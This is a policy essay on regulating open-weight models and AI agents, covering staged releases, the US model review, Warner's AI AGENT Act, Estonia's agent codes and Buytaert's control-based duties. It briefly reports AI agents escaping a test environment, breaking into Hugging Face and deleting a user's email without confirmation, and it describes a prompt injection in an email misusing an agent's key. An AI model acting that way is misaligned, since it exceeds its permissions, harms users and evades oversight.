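Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, think the choice between open and closed is too crude. They would allow openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely available. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives only trusted researchers access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Public AI safety institutes would set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, so most of the world would go without them.

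Sanfilippo's point about leaks applies to the researcher tier. Every approved download creates another copy, and one careless or dishonest recipient could publish it. A sandbox largely avoids this problem, but some safety research needs direct access to the weights.

Tse and colleagues give developers a more detailed procedure, which has six stages:

1. **Identification.** The developer lists how publication could increase misuse and accidents. The list leaves out loss of human control, because the writers found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.
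2. **Thresholds.** The developer decides what risk is unacceptable. This depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what they could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm.
3. **Analysis.** Before release, the developer simulates tampering to find the worst the model could do, and compares the result with what existing tools already allow.
4. **Evaluation.** The developer puts the model in one of three zones. It may publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one.
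5. **Mitigation.** The developer reduces the risk, mostly through measures that take effect before release, such as filtering the training data.
6. **Governance.** The developer, the hosting sites and the people who adapt the model each take on responsibilities suited to their role.

The treatment of open and closed models differs most in the yellow zone. A company that sells access can manage a moderately dangerous model by checking customers' identities and filtering their requests. A developer that publishes a model has to decide before release, and with less certainty, since reviewers often overestimate how well safeguards will last. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot usefully reclassify it, and other people have to defend against it. Tse and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can add too much risk in total, even if each release adds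 an acceptable amount.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and offered the model through its API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is some evidence against Masnick's charge, because a leading open developer delayed publication for testing and still published. But Z.ai set its own standard and judged its own model, and nothing would have obliged it to stop if the results had been bad. Its staff also helped write the framework that presents the release as an example. The framework is voluntary, although a legislature could make parts of it compulsory.

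### The American review of new models

The executive order of June 2026 gave officials from several agencies 60 days to set up the voluntary American review, which excluded open-weight models at launch. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the officials had to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers.

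Officials previewed the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two terms. Developers can give the government a model for 30 days before release, during which fewer of their own employees can use it. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released. Fortune (2026) reports that various officials, rather than a single agency, run the review. Some observers told the magazine that the exemption for open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

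The government reviews closed models before release but exempts open ones, even though a developer can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous and nobody can withdraw an open one. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped, but a review after publication could not recover the copies.

MacCarthy thinks exempting open-weight models from the review makes no sense. He points out that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. He calls the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses may face export controls. He wants Congress to replace it with a permanent, mandatory programme that explicitly covers open-weight models and bans any model that fails. He would also make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United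 States. He argues that the exemption gives away leverage that American negotiators could use to bring China into a joint scheme.

He is less convincing on the objection that testing is pointless when others can remove the guardrails. He replies that people can defeat the safety features of closed models too, so this is no reason to leave such features out. But a company that hosts a model can notice the abuse and respond, unlike one that has released the model for others to run. Tse and colleagues have a better answer, which is to modify the model as an attacker would and then test it. A mandatory American review would have to do the same, or it would certify a version that attackers will not use.

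The administration soon began to reconsider. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the August meeting said they might extend the review to open-weight models. By 13 August, the White House was reportedly preparing to do so, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). In September, however, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check what it covered. Lobbying has continued, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance pressed lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

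### Weights, agent frameworks and ordinary code

All these proposals concern models. Özcan and colleagues limit theirs to downloadable weights, because weights contain the results of expensive training and let other people repurpose the model. Tse and colleagues cover only open-weight models near the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open-source world. Amodei and MacCarthy write about models throughout, and the American order also covers models. Harris refers to "AI systems", but several of his thresholds are based on training operations or parameters, and an agent framework has neither. Under any of these schemes, Steinberger could publish OpenClaw without a test or a licence.

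There are good reasons to leave agent frameworks out. Published code is as hard to recall as published weights, as the surviving copies of Clawdbot show, but if irreversibility were enough to justify regulation, it would justify controlling every program on GitHub. The argument also requires a rare and dangerous ability. A framework contains no knowledge of viruses, and a competent programmer can write another one, so blocking its release would keep little from an attacker. A rule on frameworks would also fall on thousands of volunteers, many of whom could not afford a test, whereas frontier models come from a small number of well-funded companies.

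Regulating only the release of models leaves out much of what makes agents dangerous. When Summer Yue's agent deleted her email, the damage came from its access to her inbox and its failure to wait for confirmation. A test for cyber or biological risks would not have covered either. A rule on releasing weights also would not affect the default settings that a framework's maintainers choose.

Code can also change what a tested model can do. The security firms that matched Claude Mythos did so by combining older open-weight models, so part of the ability came from how they were combined. Examiners who test a model alone may therefore underestimate it. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests when a model's tools or agent abilities change, but a developer can act on the new result only if it has not yet published the weights. After publication, someone else can write a better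 framework that makes every existing copy more capable, and no release rule applies to that person or to the people who run the improved agent.

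## The case for registering agents in operation, and the open-source objection

Agent registration is a duty to enter an AI agent, or the person responsible for it, in an official register. It would apply to the people who run agents, whatever model or framework they use. The American and Estonian proposals of 2026 both concern agents that act on someone's behalf, and neither is meant to require a license for publishing code.

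Supporters want registration so that AI agents can be traced to whoever is behind them, stopped when necessary, and checked against a record of what they did. Suppose an online shop receives two hundred orders for the same coat overnight, all from one agent. The shop needs to know who is behind the agent so that it can ask whether the orders are genuine. Someone needs to be able to stop the agent, preferably without locking its owner out of the account. The shop and the owner also need a record of the agent's actions to work out what went wrong. A register by itself provides only the tracing. Whoever controls the agent's access has to check the register in order to revoke that access, and somebody has to keep a log of what the agent does.

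### What a register could list

A government could register published code. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed this for the largest models. According to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), his Secure AI Development Act would set up a public registry of frontier models that developers have put on the market. Officials could use such a list to see which models exist, but it would not help the shop, because thousands of people may be running the same model. It is also the only kind of register that imposes a duty on people who publish code, so if it extended to agent frameworks, everyone who published a fork might have to register it.

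A register of providers lists the companies or individuals that supply or run agents. It stays fairly short because one entry can cover millions of agents, but removing a provider cuts off all its customers, including those whose agents did nothing wrong.

A register of running agents would let officials stop one agent and leave the rest alone. But no agency registers anything at the rate agents are being created, even if OpenClaw's figure of 4.5 million new agents a week is several times too high. An operator can also copy or delete an instance in seconds, so many entries would describe agents that no longer exist.

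Registering the person behind an agent avoids this problem. People are fewer than agents and last longer, and courts can order them to pay. But if someone runs five agents, an entry with that person's name does not show which of the five placed the orders.

### The AI AGENT Act

Warner's main proposal on agents would register providers. He released the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The US Senate's record of the introduced bill shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The record lists the same length as the June draft, 25 pages, and the same references to other statutes, which suggests but does not prove that the definitions stayed the same.

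The bill is mostly about competition. Without it, large platforms such as Amazon could insist that people use the platform's own agent. The bill would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on those platforms, as long as the agent is registered.

The June draft covers what it calls a "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any of the previous twelve months. Shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can all qualify.

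A "custodial user agent provider" is any entity that "operates or offers" such an agent, explicitly including a user who runs one only for themselves. "Operates" plainly refers to running an agent, but "offers" is vaguer, and open-source developers would want to know whether it covers putting code online.

Providers must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before any of their agents uses the interfaces that platforms would have to build. The FTC may allow self-attestation, in which a provider declares that it meets the terms. The FTC, or an independent certification body it recognises, then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft leaves unclear whether the agent may work in the meantime, which matters to people who want to use a program as soon as they download it. Certification is optional, but a certified provider is presumed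 to comply unless the FTC rebuts that presumption.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* justifies registration as a way to keep out malicious apps that pose as tools for the user. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the app involved in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A register suits that danger well because the app had an identifiable developer, who offered it to many people through a platform's official channel. A person running a private agent at home has little in common with such a developer.

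The sponsor's publicity is also unclear about what the register would contain. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) promises an FTC registry "for trusted AI agents", but the draft's operative clause registers providers. The security news site CyberScoop described the register more accurately as a list of companies that supply agent software. It might therefore identify the company that supplied the agent that ordered the two hundred coats, but not the customer who was using it.

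The draft then sets out duties. An agent must:

- keep the user's data private and secure, and use it only for the task;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's instructions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request;
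- not pass its authority to another agent or company without the user's specific permission.

The draft places these duties on the agent, but nobody can sue an agent, so the provider has to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. The duties cannot be waived by contract or consent.

Nearly all of these duties protect the user. Even the record-keeping duty gives the shop no right to see the log, and users may tell their agents to delete records. Someone who used an agent to defraud the shop could lawfully have it erase the evidence, unless some other law required them to keep it. The platform would still have its own logs, which may be more useful than the agent's.

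Three provisions deal with stopping an agent. The FTC can deregister a provider if the provider, or an agent it operates or offers, has violated the duties. The draft is ambiguous about how much misconduct this takes. The deregistration clause refers only to an agent that "has violated" them, but a later clause attributes violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice". A platform may refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer has withdrawn consent. The FTC must also ensure that users can easily revoke an agent's authority and that the platform is promptly notified when they do.

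Platforms may also reject agents under their own security standards, which they must file publicly with the FTC. A platform that rejects an agent must report its reasons to the FTC and notify the provider. The provider then has a set period, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem, and can appeal. The draft includes these rules to address a fear that platforms would use security as a pretext for excluding rivals.

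The FTC would enforce all this as it enforces its rules on unfair and deceptive practices, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. In its analysis of the introduced bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear such an ordinary loss. The June draft instead has the FTC convene a working group of agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by agents.

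The technology may not be ready either. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) argues that nobody can yet keep reliable records of what an agent did and why, and that when agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. Goodman also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who finds that a duty of loyalty does not carry over easily from human agents to AI agents and would need special mechanisms in both the software and the regulations.

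The objection about records is partly too strong. The draft requires records of an agent's actions and does not mention its reasons. A program can log that it sent an order at 3:12 a.m. even if its account of why it did so is worthless. A log of actions is often enough for tracing. Deciding whether an agent was disloyal or merely mistaken requires knowing its reasons, so the duty of loyalty will be harder to enforce than the duty to keep records. Goodman does not think it is fatal for the law to come before the technology, because a capable regulator can push an industry to develop it.

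### Four people under the June draft

Suppose Maya maintains an agent framework on GitHub but runs no agents herself, so she does not operate one. She probably does not offer one either, because the draft defines a custodial user agent as software that a user has expressly authorised, and no user has authorised the code in her repository to do anything. A regulator could still argue that a free download aimed at people who want a shopping agent is an offer. If that argument succeeded, Maya would have to take reasonable measures to keep strangers' copies within the law, although she cannot inspect or correct them. Adding a sentence to the draft that excludes people who only publish code would remove the doubt.

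If Maya's project belonged to a non-profit foundation, as OpenClaw does, the FTC might have trouble enforcing the law against it. The agency's founding statute generally limits its authority to businesses run for profit. The draft has a clause widening that authority, but in what looks like a drafting error, the clause's heading includes "nonprofit organizations" while its text extends enforcement only to common carriers, such as telephone companies.

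Tom downloads Maya's framework and runs it at home. If his agent only sorts photographs on his laptop, he has no duty to register. If he wants it to shop through a large platform's new interface, the draft expressly makes him a provider, and he must register first. The rest of the law then fits him badly. He owes himself duties of loyalty and care, which he cannot waive even though they protect only him. He must also keep records for his own inspection, though he may then delete them.

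Davis Wright Tremaine, by contrast, concludes that the bill assumes consumers will get their agents from third-party providers. The firm may be describing the usual case, since most of the duties make sense only for a company that serves other people. Or the introduced bill may treat people like Tom differently from the June draft. How the bill treats them matters more for open source than any other detail of the text.

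Ines publishes a fork of Maya's framework with the logging removed, because it slowed the program down. As long as she only publishes the fork, she, like Maya, doesn't have to register it. But everyone who connects the fork to a large platform breaks the record-keeping duty, possibly without knowing it. The draft doesn't require people to state which program they run when they register, so the FTC could not easily warn them.

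The clearest case for registration is Harbour, a hosting company that runs Maya's framework for 20,000 customers. It registers once, it handles other people's data and money, and it can turn on logging or install a fix for all its customers on the same afternoon. Deregistration would be an effective sanction against Harbour, but it would stop 20,000 agents because of the conduct of some.

The duties suit Harbour, the draft probably leaves out Maya and Ines, and Tom has to register even though registering him achieves the least. A lighter tier for people who run an agent only for themselves would fix Tom's case without weakening the protection against another Cambridge Analytica. Tom might only need to prove his identity to the platform, and the fuller duties might begin only when someone runs agents for others.

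### Estonia's agent code

Estonia plans to register the link between a person and an agent. Estonians already use digital identities to sign contracts and deal with the state, and an agent that does these things for them needs a way to show whom it acts for. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, reported in June that the government wanted to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. A limited credential protects the owner by making that unnecessary. Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*, said instead that the purpose was to let the government track decisions made by AI systems, which mainly serves the authorities.

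*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes a modest plan that extends Estonia's existing system of identity and delegated authority to agents without granting them legal personhood. Some of the press had taken the announcement to mean that bots would gain legal rights, and a former minister mused that Estonia was about to create the first official non-human member of society. Ilves rejects this interpretation, and Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, has also denied that the codes give agents identities of their own.

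Officials first planned to let individuals and companies register as many agents as they liked. By October the draft let only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. The code would be kept in a shared register, where the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), relaying the public broadcaster ERR, reported that the State Chancellery had approved the draft by the deadline but no ministry had.

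The most serious criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argued that registration does not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to what the national ID card provides. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent less secure than the card and lower the security of the whole system.

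Ansper's point is about the difference between a label, which anyone can copy, and a credential, which relies on a secret key. If Tom's agent identifies itself with Tom's number, a thief's agent can give the same number, and the register will lead the police to Tom. With a credential, a service can check that the agent holds the key. But the agent keeps its key on the machine where it reads email from strangers, and a hidden instruction in an email could make it use the key for someone else's purposes. A person who signs with an ID card has some protection against such misuse because they have to type a code each time.

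On 12 November Estonia's cabinet approved a bill anyway. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act so that people could register an agent code. This leaves open the harder question of who authorised a given action. The government's stated aims are ambitious. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) lists them as distinguishing a person's own acts from an agent's, and guaranteeing that an agent's acts are safe, controlled and linked to a particular person.

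A register can help with the link, but it cannot guarantee safety, for Ansper's reasons. A code identifies a visitor as an agent, but a visitor without one may be a person or an agent using its owner's password. Because the bill makes registration optional, services could not infer anything from a missing code.

### The objection from open source

People who publish or run free software have several reasons to resist registration.

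The number of forks has no limit, and no office could examine all 81,000 forks of OpenClaw or keep up with their changes. Approval of one version would mean little once someone edited a line.

A second complaint is that registration would restrict freedom. If Tom had to register before starting an agent on his own computer, he would need the state's permission for something the open-source licence deliberately lets him do without asking. He might wait months for an answer, and he would have to tell the government something about how he lives. Many self-hosters chose to run their own software to avoid depending on a company's approval, and they are unlikely to prefer depending on a government agency's approval.

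The people regulators most need to identify will not sign up. A fraudster can download the same framework and run an agent on a rented server under a stolen identity, without registering it. The burden of registration then falls on people who were already willing to obey the law.

Thieves could steal the register and use it to choose targets, because it would link named people to software that holds their passwords and payment cards. Governments could misuse it too. Goodman notes that the FTC has been less independent since Trump v. Slaughter (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the bill's registration requirement may assume more independence than the agency now has. An administration that disliked a provider or its customers could find reasons to remove the provider from the register.

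### Asking for a credential at the point of access

Supporters of registration can reply that most of these objections don't apply if the law leaves code and home computers alone and lets a service demand a credential when an agent connects. Under the AI AGENT Act, this would work roughly as follows. Tom registers and tells the platform that his agent may spend up to $100 on groceries. The agent receives a credential limited to that task. When it connects, the platform checks that the credential is valid and that Tom's registration is in force. If Tom changes his mind, he revokes the credential and the platform stops accepting it, but his own login still works. The draft instructs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to find or write technical standards for each of these steps within 180 days.

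This answers the objection about forks. Nobody inspects or lists them, and the FTC never hears of a fork that no one connects to a large platform. Publication also doesn't trigger the duty, provided that Congress clarifies what "offers" means.

Owners would benefit from being able to revoke an agent's access at the platform. An owner in Summer Yue's position could cancel the agent's access at the mail provider instead of running to the computer. Many services already allow this for apps that connect through their official interfaces. The bill would require large platforms to offer it, although revocation would protect the mailbox only if the agent had connected through the official interface.

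That condition is the scheme's main weakness. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill gives agents a separate "door" and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. OpenClaw can run on a computer where its owner has already logged in to everything, so its clicks may look like Tom's to the platform. Such an agent might also fall outside the draft's definition, which requires a documented authorisation of limited scope, because someone who hands over a password with no conditions has not given one.

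Platforms could try to detect disguised agents, but the only dependable way to exclude them would be to make every visitor prove that they are human. Everyone would then lose some privacy, including people who have never used an agent. Without such a check, honest operators will use the official channel for agents if it is convenient and reliable, and dishonest ones will avoid it. The credential therefore helps a platform trust the agents that present one but does little to expose the others.

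The bill also covers only services with more than 50 million American users, so it would not protect a small shop, a hospital's server or a stranger's home router. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the break-in at Hugging Face shows the relevance of FTC registration and of standards for authenticating agents. But those agents got in by exploiting security flaws, and an intruder who does that doesn't have to present a credential.

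In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a different bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the bill seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Such standards do not depend on the intruder's honesty, because a network's owner can cut off an agent without knowing whose it is. They also place no duty on Maya, Tom or Ines. But they do not identify the person responsible, and an operator whose agent is shut down can start another elsewhere.

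The more of life takes place on large platforms, the closer the credential comes to being permission to run one's own software. Tom may run whatever software he likes at home, but an agent that cannot access his email, bank or usual shops is not much use to him. But those platforms do not have to admit his agent today, and the bill would give him a right of access in exchange for registration. Open-source users could end up better off, especially where a platform wants everyone to use its own assistant.

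They would benefit only if someone like Tom could meet the terms. Self-attestation that takes effect at once would take him ten minutes. A 180-day wait would defeat the purpose, since he may have changed his software a dozen times by then. The platforms' security standards could do more damage than the FTC's form. If a bank accepts only agents whose exact software an approved laboratory has tested, Tom, unlike Harbour, cannot pay for the test, and any change he makes to the code would disqualify his copy. The draft limits platforms to standards reasonably necessary to deal with a threat, and lets a rejected provider appeal to the FTC. A standard could test how an agent behaves at the interface by checking its spending limit, its rate of requests and its response to revocation. This would protect the bank without requiring Tom to run an approved program.

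## The case for giving each actor duties over what it controls

Each position so far focuses on one act, either publishing a model or running an agent. Dries Buytaert, who founded the free website software Drupal, thinks lawmakers do not have to choose between the two. In a July 2026 essay, *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes that everyone in the chain should have duties over the decisions they make. He firmly supports open weights but also believes important algorithms need oversight. He complains that much of the debate treats the decision to release a model as the only one that counts.

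### Dividing the duties

A company that hosts a closed model holds most of the control itself. Open weights divide that control among the developer, a repository such as Hugging Face, sometimes a team that fine-tunes the model, and a product builder, who connects it to data and tools. Buytaert thinks several of them may be responsible for the same incident, because each had a different opportunity to prevent it. He would divide the duties as follows:

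| Actor | What it controls | Proposed duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, capability tests, documentation and the decision to publish | Test the model and answer for the decision to release it |
| Repository | Information about a model's origin, security checks on files, and access restrictions | Show where files come from and check that nobody has tampered with them |
| Product builder | The data and tools the system can reach, which actions need approval, and what it logs | Answer for the system's permissions and deployment |
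| User | The purpose for which they use the product | Answer for deliberate misuse |

For agents, the product builder matters most, because a model's command to delete a database runs only if the agent's permissions and the database's limits allow it. Buytaert therefore treats approval steps, logs and ways to undo actions as part of AI governance.

The table has no row for the maintainers of an agent framework or for people who run agents at home. Tom, the home user in the registration example, chooses what his agent can reach, so he is a product builder as well as a user. That makes him answerable for carelessness, which the user's duty alone would not cover. But if he accepted OpenClaw's default settings, its maintainers made some of those choices for him. The principle seems to make maintainers answerable for the defaults and Tom for whatever he connects or changes. This would put a duty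 on some volunteers, but choosing a safe default takes far less work than testing a frontier model.

### Drupal, cars and bars

Anyone can copy and change Drupal's code without permission. If a site owner uses it to run a fraudulent website, Buytaert holds the owner responsible, because the owner controls the content. The Drupal project controls other things, such as how it handles reports of security flaws. When someone privately reports a flaw, the project's security team keeps the report quiet while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix with a warning to upgrade. Good timing gives site owners a fair chance to protect themselves before attackers learn of the flaw.

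*Editor's Pick*, in the Drupal trade publication The DropTimes, cautions that a content management system and an AI model are not equivalent. The comparison fits OpenClaw better than it fits model weights, because OpenClaw's maintainers can fix a flaw in the code and most owners will want the fix. A model's developer can also publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous one will keep it.

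More than a decade ago, in *Algorithms rule our lives, so who should rule them?*, Buytaert suggested regulating software somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. He was responding to Volkswagen, which had programmed its cars to deceive emissions tests. He has since dropped the comparison, because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, whereas people can use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything.

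He now prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet government safety standards, and drivers must pass a test. States limit how much alcohol drivers may have in their blood and can take away a bar's licence. In many states, a bar may also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision, and governments can regulate both cars and drivers.

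The bar is a good comparison for a company that hosts agents, since both can see how a customer behaves and stop serving them. A developer that publishes weights is more like a brewery, which never meets the drinker. The car comparison also implies more regulation than Buytaert specifies. A carmaker has to meet a standard even if its cars pose no risk of catastrophe. Buytaert wants developers to test their models, but he does not say what standard an ordinary model would have to meet or who would write it.

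### When a government could block a release

Buytaert would allow publication by default. He would let a government block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government would need clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already access?
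2. Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, or would people just get the model from another country or website?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes ordinary fraud, abuse and product failure. The test would also apply to closed models, where blocking a release could mean preventing the company from offering access.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model called Alder, which can coach someone with basic laboratory training through making a contagious virus. In trials with harmless substitutes, beginners complete most of the steps with Alder and almost none with existing tools. Some closed models contain as much of this knowledge, but the companies hosting them reliably block requests for it. No other developer is close to publishing an equivalent, and product safeguards would not stop an attacker who runs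 the bare model at home. Alder therefore meets both parts of the test, and the government may block its release.

Another developer wants to publish Birch, a model that writes convincing scam emails and finds flaws in small businesses' websites. Two open models already do this about equally well. Birch could cause real harm, but not a catastrophe, and blocking it would only send criminals to the other two. Birch meets neither part of the test, so the government must allow publication. Its developer still has to test and document it, and anyone who builds a product with it has to set sensible permissions.

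If a foreign laboratory announced that it would publish an equally dangerous model next month, blocking Alder would gain only a few weeks, and the government might have to allow the release even though Alder itself had not changed. A foreign government could reason the same way about its own laboratory. Each government would then permit a release that both would prefer to prevent, which is a reason for the international agreement that Amodei and MacCarthy want.

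Buytaert wrote that, as of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophe much easier, but he thought one eventually would.

### Treating each component separately

Buytaert divides duties among people. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), divide the AI system itself. Nobel is an engineer and the other two are law professors. They argue that calling a system "open" or "closed" hides the choices that matter, because it has eight components, each of which can be more or less open:

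- computing hardware, including the electricity to run it;
- training data;
- source code;
- model weights;
- system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour while it runs;
- operational controls and records, such as content filters, test reports and logs;
- the application layer, which includes agent frameworks;
- the people who do the work.

Anthropic, for example, publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights, while Meta has published Llama's weights but not its training data. These components also affect behaviour in different ways. xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". A rule that applied only to weights would not have covered that change.

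Openness can help or harm safety, depending on the component. Published test reports help outsiders find problems, whereas published weights let strangers remove safeguards. According to Nobel and colleagues, American law can reward the wrong choice. A developer that publishes safety evaluations creates a paper trail for people who want to sue it, but one that releases dangerous weights "as is" can argue that it no longer controls what happens. They propose studying more precise rules in five areas:

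- In liability law, legislators could protect developers who disclose information needed for audits, and narrow the defences of those who recklessly distribute dangerous components. Users could have a "duty to inquire", which might mean reading a model's documentation with more care when the stakes are higher.
- In competition law, regulators could require products from different companies to work together. Publishing weights does little for competition if a few firms control the computing power.
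- In copyright law, legislators could protect disclosure of a system's design more strongly than redistribution of raw training data.
- In trade policy, governments could control chips, which are easier to stop at a border than files. A foreign laboratory without enough chips can make less use of published weights.
- In procurement, agencies could demand open documentation and compatible interfaces even when they buy a proprietary model.

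These ideas still need research, and most come with a caveat. Broader liability, for instance, could force small community projects to close because they cannot afford a lawsuit. Changing one component can also alter the effect of the others in ways nobody can fully predict. An open agent framework gives its users little independence if it works only with a closed model whose owner can change the terms.

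The component approach makes Buytaert's duties more specific. Under it, for instance, a developer might be allowed to keep its weights private but still have to publish its test results. But a component cannot owe a duty, so lawmakers would still have to decide who is responsible for each one.

### Whether anyone would be answerable

When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits this "many hands" problem, one of four barriers to accountability in computing that Helen Nissenbaum described. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of an agent sending confidential information to the wrong group. The cause might be the user's vague instruction, the agent's planning, the plugin that retrieved the information, or the settings that allowed the message.

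Dividing duties by control could make this worse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that people who answer only for the parts they directly control may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) identify a harder case, in which several individually reasonable choices together cause a failure. The plugin's author and the person who configured the agent may both have acted reasonably, the first expecting a person to check each message and the second expecting the plugin to filter out secrets. The secret could then leak even though both had done their duty.

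A regulator can enforce many of these duties before anything goes wrong. It can check whether a repository verifies its files or whether a product keeps logs, without working out who caused an accident. Such checks do not help with failures that arise from the combination of parts. For those, Reed and colleagues would keep one primary responsible actor, the regulated organisation that uses the AI, and also hold suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This arrangement suits a bank, which has a regulator and can demand information from its suppliers, better than it suits Tom, who has neither advantage.

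Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, looks to existing law for ways to compensate victims when nobody can tell how much each party contributed to the harm. Courts can make any one of the responsible parties pay the full amount, or make each company prove that it was not at fault, and an industry can pay into a common fund. Under these rules, a victim would not have to work out each party's share before getting any money, provided that at least one party can pay.

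### Effects that outlast the developer's control

If responsibility simply followed control, a developer could shed its responsibility by publishing, and the most irreversible releases would carry the fewest duties. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models from which someone has deliberately removed every safeguard, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

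Buytaert holds the developer responsible for the decision to release, which it did control. He also accepts that control is not the only thing that matters. What the developer should have foreseen at release is therefore more important than whether it could still intervene when the harm occurred. A developer can foresee that people will strip the safeguards from its model, so it should not escape responsibility just because a stranger removed them.

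This does not make the developer responsible for everything that follows. A person who retrains the model to commit crimes controls that decision, and whoever publishes the altered version makes a new release decision. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could move some responsibility from the developers of open models to deployers and users. That makes sense for an honest hospital choosing a model, but a warning will not stop someone who wants to make a weapon.

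The developer also keeps some control after release. It can publish newly discovered flaws, as Drupal's security team does, and decide what goes into the next version. For some risks, however, its work before release is hard to replace. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that changing the model stops it from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than asking every agent builder to add a separate safeguard.

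### Evidence that may come too late

Buytaert's test requires clear evidence of danger before a government can block a release, but some of that evidence may appear only after the release, such as when a better framework reveals an ability that the developer missed. The government also needs access to the model before release. According to Transformer, developers decide whether to release a model solely on their own judgment, with no shared standards.

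The developer's duty to test would produce some of the missing evidence, especially if independent examiners could repeat the tests. Closed models can also provide a warning. Astral Codex Ten puts their lead over the best open models at about six months and expects that to be enough time to notice a danger and prepare for it. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate of only three months, which is not long for a government to recognise a new danger, test for it and reach a decision that will survive a legal challenge.

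Using closed models as a warning also complicates Buytaert's test, which compares an open model with the closed ones people can already access. If a closed model has the same dangerous knowledge, the open model's developer may argue that releasing it adds no risk. The government should therefore compare what people can actually get the two models to do.

Clear evidence that blocking a release would reduce the danger is even harder to obtain, because the effect depends on what other laboratories will publish and when. A government that had to prove this could almost never block a release. Buytaert wants blocking to be rare, but he does not distinguish a permanent ban from a short delay. A government could reasonably require less evidence for a delay of a few weeks while examiners finish their tests, because it can end the delay if it was a mistake but cannot undo a release.

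## Where existing laws put the line

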